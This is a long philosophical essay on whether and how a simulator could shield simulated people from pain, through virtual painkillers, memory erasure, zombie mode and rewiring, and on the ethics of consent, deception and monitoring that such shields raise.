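### A woman who seldom feels pain or fear

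The most encouraging human case is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who has spoken publicly about feeling almost no pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her medical history. At 65 she had a hip replaced after the joint had degenerated severely without hurting her. Her pain scores after the operation were all 0 out of 10, apart from a single 1. The next year she had surgery on a deformed thumb, normally a very painful operation, and needed nothing stronger than paracetamol afterwards.

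Cameron had accidentally cut and burned herself throughout her life, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. She felt only a pleasant glow when she ate Scotch bonnet chillies. She scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also often forgot words mid-sentence and mislaid her keys.

She has two genetic changes that reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down several substances, including anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than other people's, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son inherited only one of the changes and reports being less sensitive to pain than most people, though more sensitive than his mother.

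*Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) explains how the rarer change works. Cameron lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA at the start of a neighbouring gene, *FAAH-OUT*, including a section that normally boosts *FAAH*. When the researchers deleted the same stretch from one of the two copies in human cells, *FAAH* activity fell by about half. Chemical tags that silence genes also became more common at the start of *FAAH*, rising from about 40% to 65%.

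The effects went beyond one enzyme. In Cameron's skin cells, 797 genes were at least twice as active as in cells from four other women, and 348 were less than half as active. A gene linked to mood, *BDNF*, was ten times as active. Another gene, *ACKR3*, whose protein removes the body's natural opioids, had less than a tenth of its usual activity. Skin cells from one person can't show what happens in her brain, but several changes together may cause Cameron's condition. That might help explain why drugs that block FAAH have disappointed. One failed to relieve pain from knee arthritis, and another killed a volunteer, apparently because it also affected other targets.

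A simulator could copy the whole pattern without understanding it. The result would be someone with less pain, less fear, a better mood and a worse memory, since nobody yet knows how to get the first three without the fourth. Many people would accept a worse memory in exchange for the rest. Cameron is married, has two children, and was fit and cheerful apart from her arthritis. Her sensitivity to heat was reduced but not absent, which may be one reason she did so much better than Miss C. Luck may be another, because geneticists would probably never have heard of a person with the same genes who died in a fire at twenty.

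### Painkillers for emulated brains

Anders Sandberg thinks virtual painkillers could be much better than real ones. His *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* reports his example of a researcher wearing virtual reality gloves who pinches the tail of a simulated rat. Sandberg would treat the rat like a real one unless there was evidence that it lacked consciousness, such as simulated brain activity that looked nothing like a real rat's.

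Morphine made Cameron vomit for two days, but a virtual painkiller would not have to pass through a stomach. The simulator could apply it to one tooth for one night and then remove it completely. It could also test a change on a saved copy of the person first, although the copy might suffer instead.

The Ars Technica article goes further and argues that anyone who knows enough to create a digital brain capable of suffering should know enough to bypass its pain centres. That doesn't follow if the brain comes from a scan, because someone can copy a brain without understanding how it works. The nerve from a tooth is easy to block because anatomists know where it runs, but finding whatever makes a pain unpleasant is much harder. Disabling the wrong part might stop the person from complaining without relieving the pain.

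A simulator would also have to look after anyone damaged by a mistake. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's warning that if doctors may not pull the plug on a biological patient, they may not pull it on the corresponding emulation either. He imagines large numbers of damaged emulations needing care. A simulator who tried ten versions of hedonic rewiring and got nine wrong might have nine patients to care for.

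### Grief, fear and the people who watch

According to the Ars Technica article, virtual painkillers protect an animal completely only if pain is its sole source of suffering. People also suffer without physical pain. Blocking pain signals would do nothing for a widow's grief or for the misery of a man whose employer humiliates him in front of his children.

Raising the widow's mood would help her. On Pearce's scale her worst week might be a 3, though she would still feel much worse than she did before her husband died. Whether this counts as grief or only a fall in contentment depends partly on what people want from grief. Many would be horrified by a pill that let them feel fairly good at their child's funeral. Agarwal and Edelman's wider self-model wouldn't help her, because she wants her husband back, and that goal is unattainable. Humiliation depends on what people believe about their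 standing with others, so the simulator could remove it only by changing what they believe or care about, which is close to building minds content with whatever happens to them.

Fear is hard to remove completely. An American woman known as S.M. has lost most of her amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, to a rare disease. Snakes, haunted houses and horror films don't frighten her, and she has walked into dangerous situations most people would avoid. Yet she panicked when Justin Feinstein and colleagues had her breathe air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide. A simulator who disabled the amygdala in simulated people might not discover that they could still panic until one of them was drowning.

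Rewiring also affects the people around the sufferer. If the simulator rewires only the man with toothache, his wife may still be upset by his swollen jaw, unless he can convince her that he is fine. If it rewires everyone, people may find it harder to tell when someone is in pain. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people with congenital insensitivity to pain. They could recognise pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone, but when they saw injuries without the victim's face, they tended to underestimate how much the injuries hurt. In a fully rewired town nobody would wince, so people would lose the most useful clue to pain. Losing it would be a serious problem only if the rewiring failed for someone, such as a child whose parents had never seen anyone in pain.

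### The same history and the same person

Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, named his fellow plotters after days of torture. If a simulator had given him something like asymbolia, he might have told his interrogators nothing. In 1811 the novelist Fanny Burney had a breast removed without an anaesthetic, and she later wrote her sister a harrowing account of it. If she hadn't minded the pain, she would have written a different letter. And if nobody had minded the pain of surgery, doctors in Boston would probably have had little reason to crowd into a demonstration of ether in 1846.

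Pearce's gradients would do less damage to the record. If Fawkes's wellbeing were 2 on the rack and 12 off it, he would still want to get off, so he might still talk. But the shift would change decisions about how long to live. Fawkes apparently jumped from the scaffold and broke his neck before the executioner could cut him open alive. If his worst minute had still been pleasant, he would have had no reason to die sooner. Burney's letter would also be wrong, because she would remember the operation as a slightly dull part of a wonderful year.

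The simulator could plant the right letter and steer Fawkes into the right confession, as Turchin's AI steers history towards known events. This would reproduce the documents but not the people who originally produced them. That may not matter to a historian who only wants to know what happened next. In the HedWeb reply on ancestor simulations, Pearce suggests that advanced beings could formally simulate their ancestors' behaviour, as we simulate the weather, without creating anyone who suffers. But anyone who wants to bring Burney back must recreate the woman who wrote the letter.

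The simulator could avoid this conflict by letting her live her life unaltered and rewiring her afterwards. That would protect her only from later suffering, and she might not survive the change as the same person. If survival depends on memories, character and plans continuing from day to day, a virtual painkiller threatens it no more than a dentist's injection does. It is less clear whether she would survive a permanent change of mood. In 2006, Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease after surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in their brains. The treatment worked well on their movements, but 19 of them said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves.

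A person can feel like a stranger without being one, though families may have their own view. In a 2015 study, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols surveyed 248 relatives and friends of people with degenerative brain diseases. Changes in moral character made the patients seem like different people far more than memory loss did. By that standard, Cameron's forgetfulness would hardly matter, but a woman whose rewiring left her indifferent to other people's injuries might seem like a different person. If Klein is right about asymbolia, rewiring that copied it would also make her indifferent to her own injuries.

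The simulator can at least ask for her consent first, which it can't do before creating her. Her consent would mean little if the simulator had already adjusted her to give it. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) imagines a device hidden in a person's body that lets somebody else alter their mood, intelligence and personality by remote control. Chomanski thinks it could be permissible to create a person with such a device if everyone who might control it were reliably just, but not in a world of selfish or cruel people. Anyone who can rewire a simulated person's pain has much the same power, and could increase the pain as easily as reduce it.

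A trial period might help. The simulator could rewire her for a month, restore her old sensitivity, and then let her choose between two conditions she had experienced. But she would have to choose while in one of them. With her old sensitivity, she might choose rewiring because her back hurt that morning, and if she were rewired, she might be too contented to see the point of going back.

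## Whether people who never find out are wronged

Suppose a shield works perfectly. The man with the bad tooth feels no pain all night, and his false memory of pain causes no dread. Nobody in his world ever learns what the simulator did, so he won't complain, though he might if he knew.

People can have grounds for complaint without being worse off. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you're out, naps in your bed on his own bedding, and leaves no trace. You would probably be furious if you found out, although the nap did you no harm. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* also allows for wrongs without harm, such as when someone exposes another person to undue risk and no harm results. A simulator who relied on an untested shield and got lucky would have wronged the man in this way.

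Whether someone who never finds out is also worse off depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists hold that only how experiences feel matters, so a secret that never affects someone's feelings can't harm them. On a desire theory, a person's life goes better when they get what they want, whether or not they know it. An objective-list theory counts certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, as good for people even if they don't want or enjoy them.

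### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like. Customers float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, unaware of the tank, and think they are making a friend or writing a great novel. Nozick expects most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things and not just seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with reality. If he is right, we care about more than how our lives feel.

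Experiments only partly support Nozick. Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American students to imagine that they were already in the machine. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave, compared with 13% of those told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail and half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In another study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would enter the machine but 53% would take an "experience pill" instead. Some of the reluctance seems to be about being wired up in a tank, and some about leaving a familiar life. But nearly half refused the pill, which suggests that many people want more than pleasant experiences.

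Unlike the customers of Nozick's experience machine, the man with toothache didn't choose to enter his world and has no body or life outside it to return to. But most of his life isn't fake in the way that worried Nozick. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, argues that friendship, love, achievement and knowledge could all be genuine in a virtual world if its inhabitants were conscious. The man's wife really does love him, and only his shielded hours resemble the machine.

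Suppose a simulated woman remembers thirty hours of labour without painkillers and is proud of how she coped, but the simulator had put her in zombie mode, without consciousness, for the worst ten. On an objective-list theory, she lacks part of the achievement she thinks she has. On a desire theory, she is worse off if she wanted to get through it herself. A hedonist would count only her pride, which is as pleasant as if she had earned it. The loss seems small compared with ten hours of agony, and many women would accept the exchange, but some would want to be asked first.

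### Silence, lies and surveillance

One argument holds that if we are in a simulation, its makers are bad people, because a good simulator would not deceive us. The pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear finds this argument fairly weak. He thinks the simulator would owe us the truth, other things being equal, but that even a modest reason could excuse keeping quiet. The makers of an ancestor simulation would have such a reason, since a medieval farmer who knew she was living in a computer would no longer think or behave much like a medieval farmer.

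This excuse works better for silence than for false memories. As Saad notes, the hypothesis that we live in a simulation is arguably a claim about what our world is made of and where it came from. If so, the farmer is right that her cow is ill and wrong only about what cows ultimately are. But when the simulator skips her night of kidney pain and gives her a memory of it, the simulator gives her a false belief about her own past. A critic of Turchin's plan objected that doing this to billions of people looked like manipulation, and asked why the AI didn't just tell them the truth and let them leave.

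Turchin's plan at least ends the deception, because the AI gradually explains everything in the afterlife. It is a little like a drug trial in which patients learn at the end who received the placebo, except that trial volunteers agree beforehand that they may get one. If a historian instead switches off the simulation when the research is finished, the people in it never learn the truth.

A simulator could also wrong people by controlling their minds, even without giving them false beliefs. *Blessed Are the Forgetful* (2017) reports the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg's view that people are uneasy about memory-erasing machines mainly because they would be handing control of their minds to others, with no way to get it back. Simulated people, however, never had that control to give up.

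A shield with a pain threshold must also constantly monitor every brain. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* treats such monitoring as a wrong in itself when a company does it to Emma, its imaginary emulated person, usually without her knowledge. But Emma's makers read her thoughts to keep her safe for other people and useful to them. A nurse who watches an unconscious patient's monitors does nothing wrong, because the nurse is looking after the patient. People running a simulation could defend their monitoring in the same way if they looked only for pain, but not if they kept the recordings for research.

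Hedonists can't count undetected surveillance as a harm, although they can worry about what the simulator might do with so much power. Desire theorists can count it as a harm to anyone who wants privacy, which is nearly everyone. Objective-list theorists can count it as a harm if they include privacy or self-government on their list, as many would.

### The ethics of erasing memories

Philosophers have discussed most of these questions by considering ordinary people who want to forget something. Their usual example is the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004), in which a couple each pay a company to erase the other from their memory. Grau, in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind and the Morality of Memory*, calls the procedure a kind of reverse experience machine, because it takes experiences away, whereas Nozick's machine supplies them. Both make people more comfortable but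 leave them ignorant of the truth.

A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, should welcome the procedure whenever it works well. On this view, using it is a duty if it is the most efficient way to increase happiness. Grau thinks this misses a loss that viewers of the film feel. Joel realises halfway through the procedure that he doesn't want to lose Clementine, and it is no comfort that he will soon forget the loss.

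A loss may harm someone who never notices it. Grau borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, of a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back but treat him politely to his face. The man never finds out or suffers from it, but most of us think it is a misfortune for him. Steven Luper distinguishes harms that *wound* from harms that *deprive*, and Grau argues that erasing a memory can deprive a person of the truth without wounding them.

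A hedonist will ask why truth should matter if it only makes people miserable. Grau admits he can't prove it does, but points out that hedonists can't prove that pleasure matters either. Everyone eventually reaches a value they can't justify further. This is a fair reply to a hedonist who demands proof, but it gives nobody a reason to change sides.

In *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, Erler (2022) distinguishes two things people may mean by living truthfully. One is having accurate beliefs about your own life, including the important parts of your past, and the other is giving other people an accurate picture of who you are. If the simulator skips his night, the man with toothache falls short on both. He falsely believes he lay awake in pain, and he sincerely tells his sister that he did.

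Human memory is often inaccurate, but it may still be reliable enough for this to matter. Erler discusses a study in which Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked people how they had heard about the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Two and a half years later, their accounts scored an average of 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy, or about 42%. A study of memories of the September 11 attacks found a higher average, about 70% after three years. Erler also points out that a score of 42% is better understood as a measure of how much of the experience a typical memory preserves, and doesn't mean that most memories are simply false.

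By that measure, a false memory from zombie mode might do fairly well, because the man really did pace the bedroom, curse the dentist and wake his wife at three. The memory is wrong only about whether any of it hurt. But he would care about that most, and accuracy about the rest wouldn't make up for it.

Erler thinks truthfulness matters but can be outweighed by other things. Few people would tell a soldier with post-traumatic stress to keep a memory that was ruining his life. In a milder case, adapted from Walter Glannon, a young scientist makes an embarrassing mistake in a conference talk. The memory will spur him to do important work if he keeps it, but he will feel much less anguish if he erases it. Erler thinks it would be better to keep the memory but not wrong to erase it.

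A simulator can use the argument about the soldier but not the one about the scientist. Relief from agony may be worth some loss of truth no matter who provides it, as when a doctor treats a patient too ill to decide. But the scientist is entitled to choose a comfortable life over an impressive one because it is his life. If a simulator secretly made that choice for him, he would have a complaint even if he ended up happier. Erler deals only with people who choose to forget, but a simulator that never asks is closer to forced erasure, which Erler sets aside as plainly wrong.

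Erler notes that victims who forget abuse also have less reason to oppose it. A simulator that erased every memory of torture might leave a society with no strong wish to abolish torture. False memories of torture would avoid this problem, because the victims would still know what their torturers had done to them.

Truthfulness therefore gives a simulator a reason to prefer some shields to others. If the simulator weakens the pain signal from the man's tooth, he has a mild toothache and remembers it accurately, though he doesn't know why it was mild. Erasure, skipping and zombie mode all leave a gap or a falsehood in his memory, so a simulator that could have used a virtual painkiller would need a reason to choose one of them instead.

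### Agreeing to be simulated

Nobody can consent to being created, in a simulation or anywhere else. Philosophy Bear imagines a simulator defending herself to one of her creations. She asks whether he would rather never have existed, and he says no. She explains that she has a limited budget, that she would lose it if she simulated a paradise, and that she has made sure his life is worth living. She then asks him how she has wronged him.

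If her shields also worked, this would be a strong defence, but it would justify only what she had to do to create him. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* quotes Schwitzgebel's observation that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once supported her pay rise. Similarly, giving someone a good life doesn't entitle the simulator to lie to him if he could have had the same life without the lie.

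Philosophy Bear also suggests that the people in a simulation might have agreed to enter it and then forgotten, or that the simulator might know they would agree if they understood everything. The first suggestion raises the question of whether the person inside is still the person who agreed. The second is only a prediction about consent. Surgeons rely on such predictions when a patient is unconscious, but not once the patient can answer.

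Turchin would leave out people who have refused to be simulated and those the AI predicts would refuse. An AI that generated minds at random could also discard any model of a person who wouldn't want to come back. If 10 billion of the 100 billion people in history would refuse, and the AI's predictions were right 99% of the time, it would simulate 100 million people who would have refused and leave out 900 million who would have agreed. Yudkowsky's worry applies here too, since a model accurate enough to make the prediction might itself be a person.

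Turchin makes a stranger proposal for people who are divided about living. He thinks that most people who want to die want to escape from something an AI could fix, such as unrequited love or intense pain. In extreme cases, the AI could split a person into two personalities, one made from the parts that want to live and the other from the parts that want to disappear, and then switch off the second. But a man who wanted to die may not have wanted a more cheerful version of himself to carry on with his name and his children. On a desire theory, the split would then only half satisfy his wish at best, even though it seems to give both personalities what they want.

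Turchin also suggests overriding some refusals. A woman might refuse resurrection because she is afraid that an evil AI will resurrect her. If a kind AI respects her refusal, only the evil one is likely to bring her back. So he thinks the kind AI should probably work out what she would want if she understood this, rather than take her words literally. Doctors sometimes reason this way about frightened patients, but an AI that can reinterpret any refusal as a misunderstanding no longer needs anyone's consent.

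A simulator could get consent from people who are already alive before simulating them. Saad lists participants' consent as one way simulated experiments might be ethically better than real ones. For example, a volunteer could read a full description of the shields before anyone scanned her brain. The simulated volunteer would remember agreeing, unless the experiment required her to forget.

People who begin life inside a simulation could at least consent to *staying*. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene described a variation on the experience machine in which you wake up in a white room and a woman tells you that the life you know is a program you chose forty years ago. Her company interrupts its customers every ten years to ask whether they want to continue, and you have said yes three times. If you say yes again, you'll return to your life with no memory of the conversation.

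A simulator could give the medieval farmer the same interview. It would be a terrible shock, and erasing her memory of it afterwards wouldn't undo that. She would also need somewhere to go if she said no, such as an early place in Turchin's afterlife. If her only alternative to going back were deletion, her consent would mean very little.

### Sun Probe and contentment by design

One way to avoid a refusal is to create people who will never want to refuse. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious, intelligent scientific instrument whose makers designed it to want to dive into the sun. It will send back valuable data and feel intense pleasure as it dissolves. It knows its makers gave it this desire and is delighted that they did. It regards the mission as a free expression of its deepest values.

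Nobody deceives Sun Probe, and it gets exactly what it wants. On a simple desire theory, it therefore has no complaint, although it might have one on a theory based on what it *would* want after free reflection. A hedonist can object only that a longer life might have contained more pleasure. On an objective-list theory, Sun Probe has knowledge and achievement but may lack independence, depending on whether it could ever have chosen differently.

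Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial enough, Sun Probe lacks self-respect, and its makers did wrong by building it that way. They also think makers should give such beings a chance to examine and change their values. Steve Petersen is more permissive. He imagines a "Person-o-matic", a machine that produces artificial people to order, and argues that it could be permissible to order people who want above all to serve us.

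If a simulator rewires a woman so that toothaches no longer bother her, she can still leave a bad marriage or complain about her wages. She loses one reason for acting but keeps her other values. But if the simulator rewires her so that humiliation no longer bothers her, she may stay with an employer who humiliates her every day, and cheerfully defend him. She doesn't suffer, but her opinion of her own life is no longer good evidence that anyone is treating her well. This is close to the lack of self-respect that Schwitzgebel and Garza object to in Sun Probe.

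Simulated people are also worse off in one way than Sun Probe, which knows where its desires came from and so could in principle question them. A woman whose simulator has secretly made her content has no reason to ask why she feels that way.

A simulated person's approval afterwards doesn't settle whether she was wronged. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that nobody can consent in advance to the process that produces their consent, and that someone who is thoroughly deceived can't give informed consent. It also notes that we demand much better evidence of consent from someone donating a kidney to a stranger than from someone having a routine operation for their own good. By that standard, a simulator needs stronger evidence of consent when it makes people content for the sake of its research than when it does so for their benefit.

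### The parent of a child in zombie mode

Shielding one person can also wrong others. In *Memory, desire, and value in Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Driver (2009) doesn't rule out erasing memories, but says that if doing so harms the other person in the relationship, as it seems to harm Joel in the film, that harm counts too.

In a harsher case, the simulator uses zombie mode to switch off a six-year-old girl's consciousness for ten hours while she has a severe ear infection. Her body goes on screaming. Her parents, who are fully conscious, sit up with her all night, hold her and beg the doctor to come.

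Suppose the girl's pain would have been 8 out of 10, each parent's distress is 5, and badness is proportional to the level. Without a shield, the night contains 80 points of suffering for the girl and 100 for her parents. With the shield, the parents' 100 points remain, more than half of the original 180. If the threshold for shielding is 8, the simulator doesn't shield the parents.

The parents suffer because zombie mode preserves the girl's behaviour. The simulator could put the parents in zombie mode as well, but the grandmother might be listening at the door and suffer too. A virtual painkiller would let the whole family sleep, but it would change what happened that night.

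A commenter on *The value of consciousness as a pivotal question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a mother robot pleading for her baby robot. If neither had any experience, the commenter would be inclined to dissect the baby, since nothing anyone did to it could change how the mother felt. The mother in the simulated family does have feelings, so the simulator can't treat the girl's screams as harmless when her mother can hear them, even if the girl is a zombie and the same treatment might be acceptable with nobody watching.

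For a hedonist, the mother's night is as bad for her as if her daughter had really been in pain. On a desire theory, she had what she wanted most, because her daughter wasn't hurting, although she didn't know it. But she also wanted to comfort her daughter, and she couldn't because there was nobody to comfort. An objective-list theorist can count her love as real and good for her, and her serious mistake about what was happening to her daughter as bad for her.

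Most parents would rather be fooled than have their child in agony, so the mother probably can't complain that the simulator used zombie mode instead of doing nothing. But she can complain that it didn't spare her daughter in a way that would also have ended her own worry, or that it didn't at least tell her the truth once the night was over.

The mother's complaint would be stronger if the girl died before morning. Parents who agree to heavy sedation for a dying child can say goodbye first, while the child can still hear them. This mother would say goodbye to a daughter who seemed to hear and answer her but had felt nothing since the evening before.

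## How anyone could tell whether a shield works

Suppose the mother of the screaming girl did learn about zombie mode, and asked the simulator how it knew that her daughter had felt nothing. The girl couldn't tell them, because she would remember a night of pain whether or not zombie mode had worked. The simulator could answer that it reads every state of every brain in its world, which no doctor can do. But it would still need a way to infer from a brain state what someone feels.

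### Access, monitoring and prevention

The philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley have proposed a strategy called Access, Monitor, Prevent. Its first rule is to create an advanced digital mind only if there is a reliable way of knowing what it experiences. Its makers then monitor the mind's states and keep it out of any associated with suffering.

Access to a simulated person's experiences comes from comparing her with a human being. Saad and Bradley call two systems "functionally connected" if one could turn into the other in steps that each replace no more than a tenth of the parts and preserve the organisation that determines behaviour. The laws of nature must allow these steps, but nobody has to carry them out. If a simulated woman is functionally connected to some possible healthy, rational adult, Saad and Bradley conclude from the dancing qualia argument that her experiences can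 differ only slightly from that adult's, so she isn't in agony if the adult is comfortable.

This assumes less than functionalism does. Saad and Bradley imagine a copy of you made of antimatter. It has the same organisation as you, but nobody could swap its parts for yours one by one, because matter and antimatter destroy each other on contact. The dancing qualia argument therefore can't rule out that the copy feels pain where you feel pleasure. The same doubt would apply to a computer made of materials that couldn't work alongside neurons.

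Once the simulator has access, it looks for markers of suffering, such as groans, complaints and any patterns that neuroscientists have found in the brains of people in pain. Saad and Bradley would prefer a stricter rule that allows only states known to be free of suffering. An unfamiliar state that matches no known marker would pass the first test but fail the stricter one, because nobody has shown that it is free of suffering.

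Memory erasure clearly fails this test in the case of the man with toothache. The markers appear at eleven at night and stay until morning, regardless of what he reports at breakfast. If the simulation is rolled back, the markers are still in the record of the discarded run.

Zombie mode is harder to check. If the program that moves the girl's body keeps her functional organisation, the method implies that she is in pain. If it doesn't, she is no longer connected to any human being, and the method can't be used to judge whether she is in pain. Saad and Bradley suggest lowering the chance of suffering by leaving out features that major theories consider necessary for consciousness, such as a global workspace, a hub that makes information available to the whole mind. Suppose the simulator gives one such theory a 30% chance of being right and a rival theory 20%, and the zombie program lacks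 a feature required by each. That still leaves up to a 50% chance that the girl feels something. Saad and Bradley would also use this approach only on systems that have never been conscious, because taking consciousness away from someone who has it might harm them much as death does. One night of zombie mode seems closer to sleep, provided her consciousness returns.

Rewiring has a similar problem. Under the basic strategy, a simulator can't just remove a "pain centre", because the result would no longer match a normally functioning human. A simulator that makes the change therefore loses its means of checking whether it worked. Saad and Bradley propose also allowing comparisons with people on drugs, including morphine and ketamine. A simulated man on virtual morphine could then be compared with a real man on morphine, who can describe what it is like. Similarly, a simulator that copied Jo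 Cameron's genes could rely on Cameron's account of her own life. This is a good reason to copy a condition that real people have had instead of inventing a new one.

Saad and Bradley offer some rules of thumb for experiences that no human has had. One is that an experience made up of just two neutral experiences involves no suffering. Another is that a neutral experience stays neutral if only its length changes. The second rule seems doubtful, since a faint hum is neutral for a minute and maddening after eight hours. The first may be true but hard to apply. Orange juice and toothpaste are each pleasant enough, but they taste horrible together. The mixture arguably isn't made up of just the two original tastes, so the rule could still hold, but whoever runs the simulation would need to know that in advance.

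A simulator could also proceed gradually, approving one small change and then using the changed mind as the starting point for the next. Saad and Bradley accept that each step weakens access a little. If each change has a 1% chance of introducing distress that the monitoring misses, the chance that at least one of 100 changes does so is 63%.

The method doesn't work for minds built very differently from ours. An AI system trained on data or programmed with explicit rules almost certainly has no series of small steps connecting it to a human brain, so Saad and Bradley's strategy would forbid creating an advanced one. They think the strategy best suits emulations of human brains. Even then, someone has to establish that the connection exists without building the intermediate systems, because building them would create the minds whose safety is in question. Supporters of integrated information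 theory can also reject the dancing qualia argument, on which the whole method depends.

### Emma and her employers

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine how this sort of monitoring would work in a company. Their emulated person, Emma, is created around 2080. Her makers set many features of her brain to the average of thousands of volunteers' brains, so her mind is barely coherent at first. She needs the equivalent of several million years of processing to reach even a dreamlike or psychotic state, and about another million to think clearly. The company then tests her and erases her memory when she makes a choice it dislikes. It also rolls her back to earlier states instead of letting her sleep. She does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

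Here the company uses erasure and rollback for its own purposes, not to protect Emma. But an inspector who interviewed her on an ordinary morning would meet a rested woman with no complaints, just as they would if a benevolent simulator had been looking after her.

The company could monitor Emma and block any state known to correspond to human pain. Bradley and Saad doubt this would be enough. For much of her training, her brain is in states far outside the normal human range, which neuroscientists may not be able to interpret. She might even undergo "alien harms", kinds of suffering that no human can have or imagine. Disabling her pain centre from the start might make her suffer less, but it would probably also impair her, judging by the lives of people born without pain. Once the company sells her services, it can't control what every customer does to her, even if they have all signed a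 licence.

This matters more because the company has an incentive to keep Emma from *appearing* to suffer, whether or not she does. Suppose its engineers find 20 changes that stop her complaining, of which 15 relieve her distress and 5 only stop her mentioning it. If the company tests only for complaints, all 20 will pass, and it will probably choose the cheapest. If that is one of the 5, Emma will end up silent and miserable, even if nobody involved is cruel.

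Emma would also be very difficult to monitor. At one stage the company puts her through about 10 million years of experience in just under two years. If a single copy did all of it, about two months of her life would pass every second. Only software could monitor her at that speed, and the company would write it.

Mistreating Emma could be seriously wrong even if, as the company might reply, she probably isn't conscious. The manuscript of the same paper, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, puts the chance that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more. It also argues that nobody could reasonably give less than a 1% chance that her interests are comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, mistreating her for 10 million years would be equivalent, in expectation, to mistreating a human for 100,000 years.

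### Evidence that the shields destroy

People inside a simulation are poor witnesses to whether a shield worked, partly because of the shields themselves. After erasure or a rollback, the man with toothache says that he slept well, just as he would if he had never been in pain. After skipping, he sincerely describes eight hours of pain that never happened. In zombie mode, the girl's screams are no more useful as evidence than her memories, because she would scream whether or not the method worked.

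Rewiring leaves the man better able to report any suffering, as long as it hasn't damaged his ability to complain. An inspector could restore his old sensitivity the next day and ask about the night, which he still remembers. If he had been in distress but unable to show it, like the surgical patients on curare, he might now say so. This check is useless if the simulator has also erased his memory of the night, so using both shields as an extra precaution would recreate Dennett's mixture of curare and an amnesia drug.

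Otherwise an inspector has to rely on records from outside the simulated world. For each episode of pain, a useful log would list:

- when the computer ran the person's mind, and when it didn't
- any other program detailed enough to contain a model of that person, since the false memories have to come from somewhere
- the markers of suffering that appeared, including those in discarded runs
- every change to anyone's memory.

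The log also has to be kept where the simulator can't reach it, since someone able to edit a simulated brain could also edit a file. An outsider could keep a digital fingerprint of each day's log, which would no longer match if the simulator later changed the log. Keeping readings of the markers would be safer than keeping complete copies of brain states. An inspector could use a complete copy to rerun the night and see what happened, but if the shield had failed, the rerun would put the man through the toothache again.

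Inspectors could not check every episode of pain, so they would have to take samples. If they check 3 million randomly chosen episodes and find no failures, they can be about 95% confident that the shield fails less than once in a million episodes. That rate would be excellent in medicine, but if 100 billion people each have 1,000 episodes of pain, one failure in a million still means 100 million unshielded episodes. Inspectors would also miss any failures that their markers could not detect.

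Bradley and Saad think that Emma may well need a welfare officer inside the company, but that this would be far from enough. They tentatively suggest a tax, with a rate based on how strongly a system shows the markers of having moral interests, multiplied by how badly its owner would be treating it if it did have them. Suppose Emma scores 0.8 for markers and 0.5 for mistreatment, which gives 0.4. If the company trained her never to talk about her feelings and this cut the first score to 0.2, the tax would fall by three quarters even though the company treated her no better. The tax should therefore depend on features that are hard to hide, such as how her mind is organised, rather than on what she says.

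### What people inside could know

People inside a simulation can't read its logs, but anyone with a toothache has direct evidence against Bostrom's suggestion that all suffering is an illusion. A toothache isn't evidence against Turchin's version, in which a simulator blocks only unbearable pain.

Turchin wrote that he wasn't in intense suffering at that moment, so he could still be in a simulation of the kind he favours. A critic on LessWrong asked whether someone in agony should think such a simulation less likely. Turchin agreed, but said that in a long life he had never suffered that intensely. He didn't accept other people's reports as evidence, because a memory of intense suffering isn't itself intense.

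The critic then brought up endometriosis, a disease that affects about one woman in ten, and women who had written online that the pain made them want to die. If a simulator had switched off their consciousness, they would have felt the pain getting worse, then nothing, then that it was over, and would have had no agony to describe. The critic said the same applies to tortured prisoners of war. Turchin replied that an unconscious woman could still send messages about pain, as language models can already do, and that a simulator could copy these from her earlier messages or from a similar woman's. It could then compute her memories without hurting her.

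Each of them is right about a different shield. Suppose that, before hearing any reports, you think there is an 80% chance that nobody is shielding you and the people around you, a 10% chance that a shield blocks agony and nobody ever reports any, and a 10% chance that a shield blocks agony but fakes reports and memories of it. The table shows how these probabilities should change.

| What you learn | No shield | Open shield | Shield with faked reports |
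|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Other people report agony | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| You are in agony yourself | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Other people's reports therefore lower the total probability of a shield from 20% to 11%, but they aren't evidence against a shield that would have produced the same reports. The woman in the middle of an attack knows she is suffering, though she can't prove it to Turchin. A week later, even she can't be sure that she suffered, because a shield that fakes memories would have left her with the same ones.

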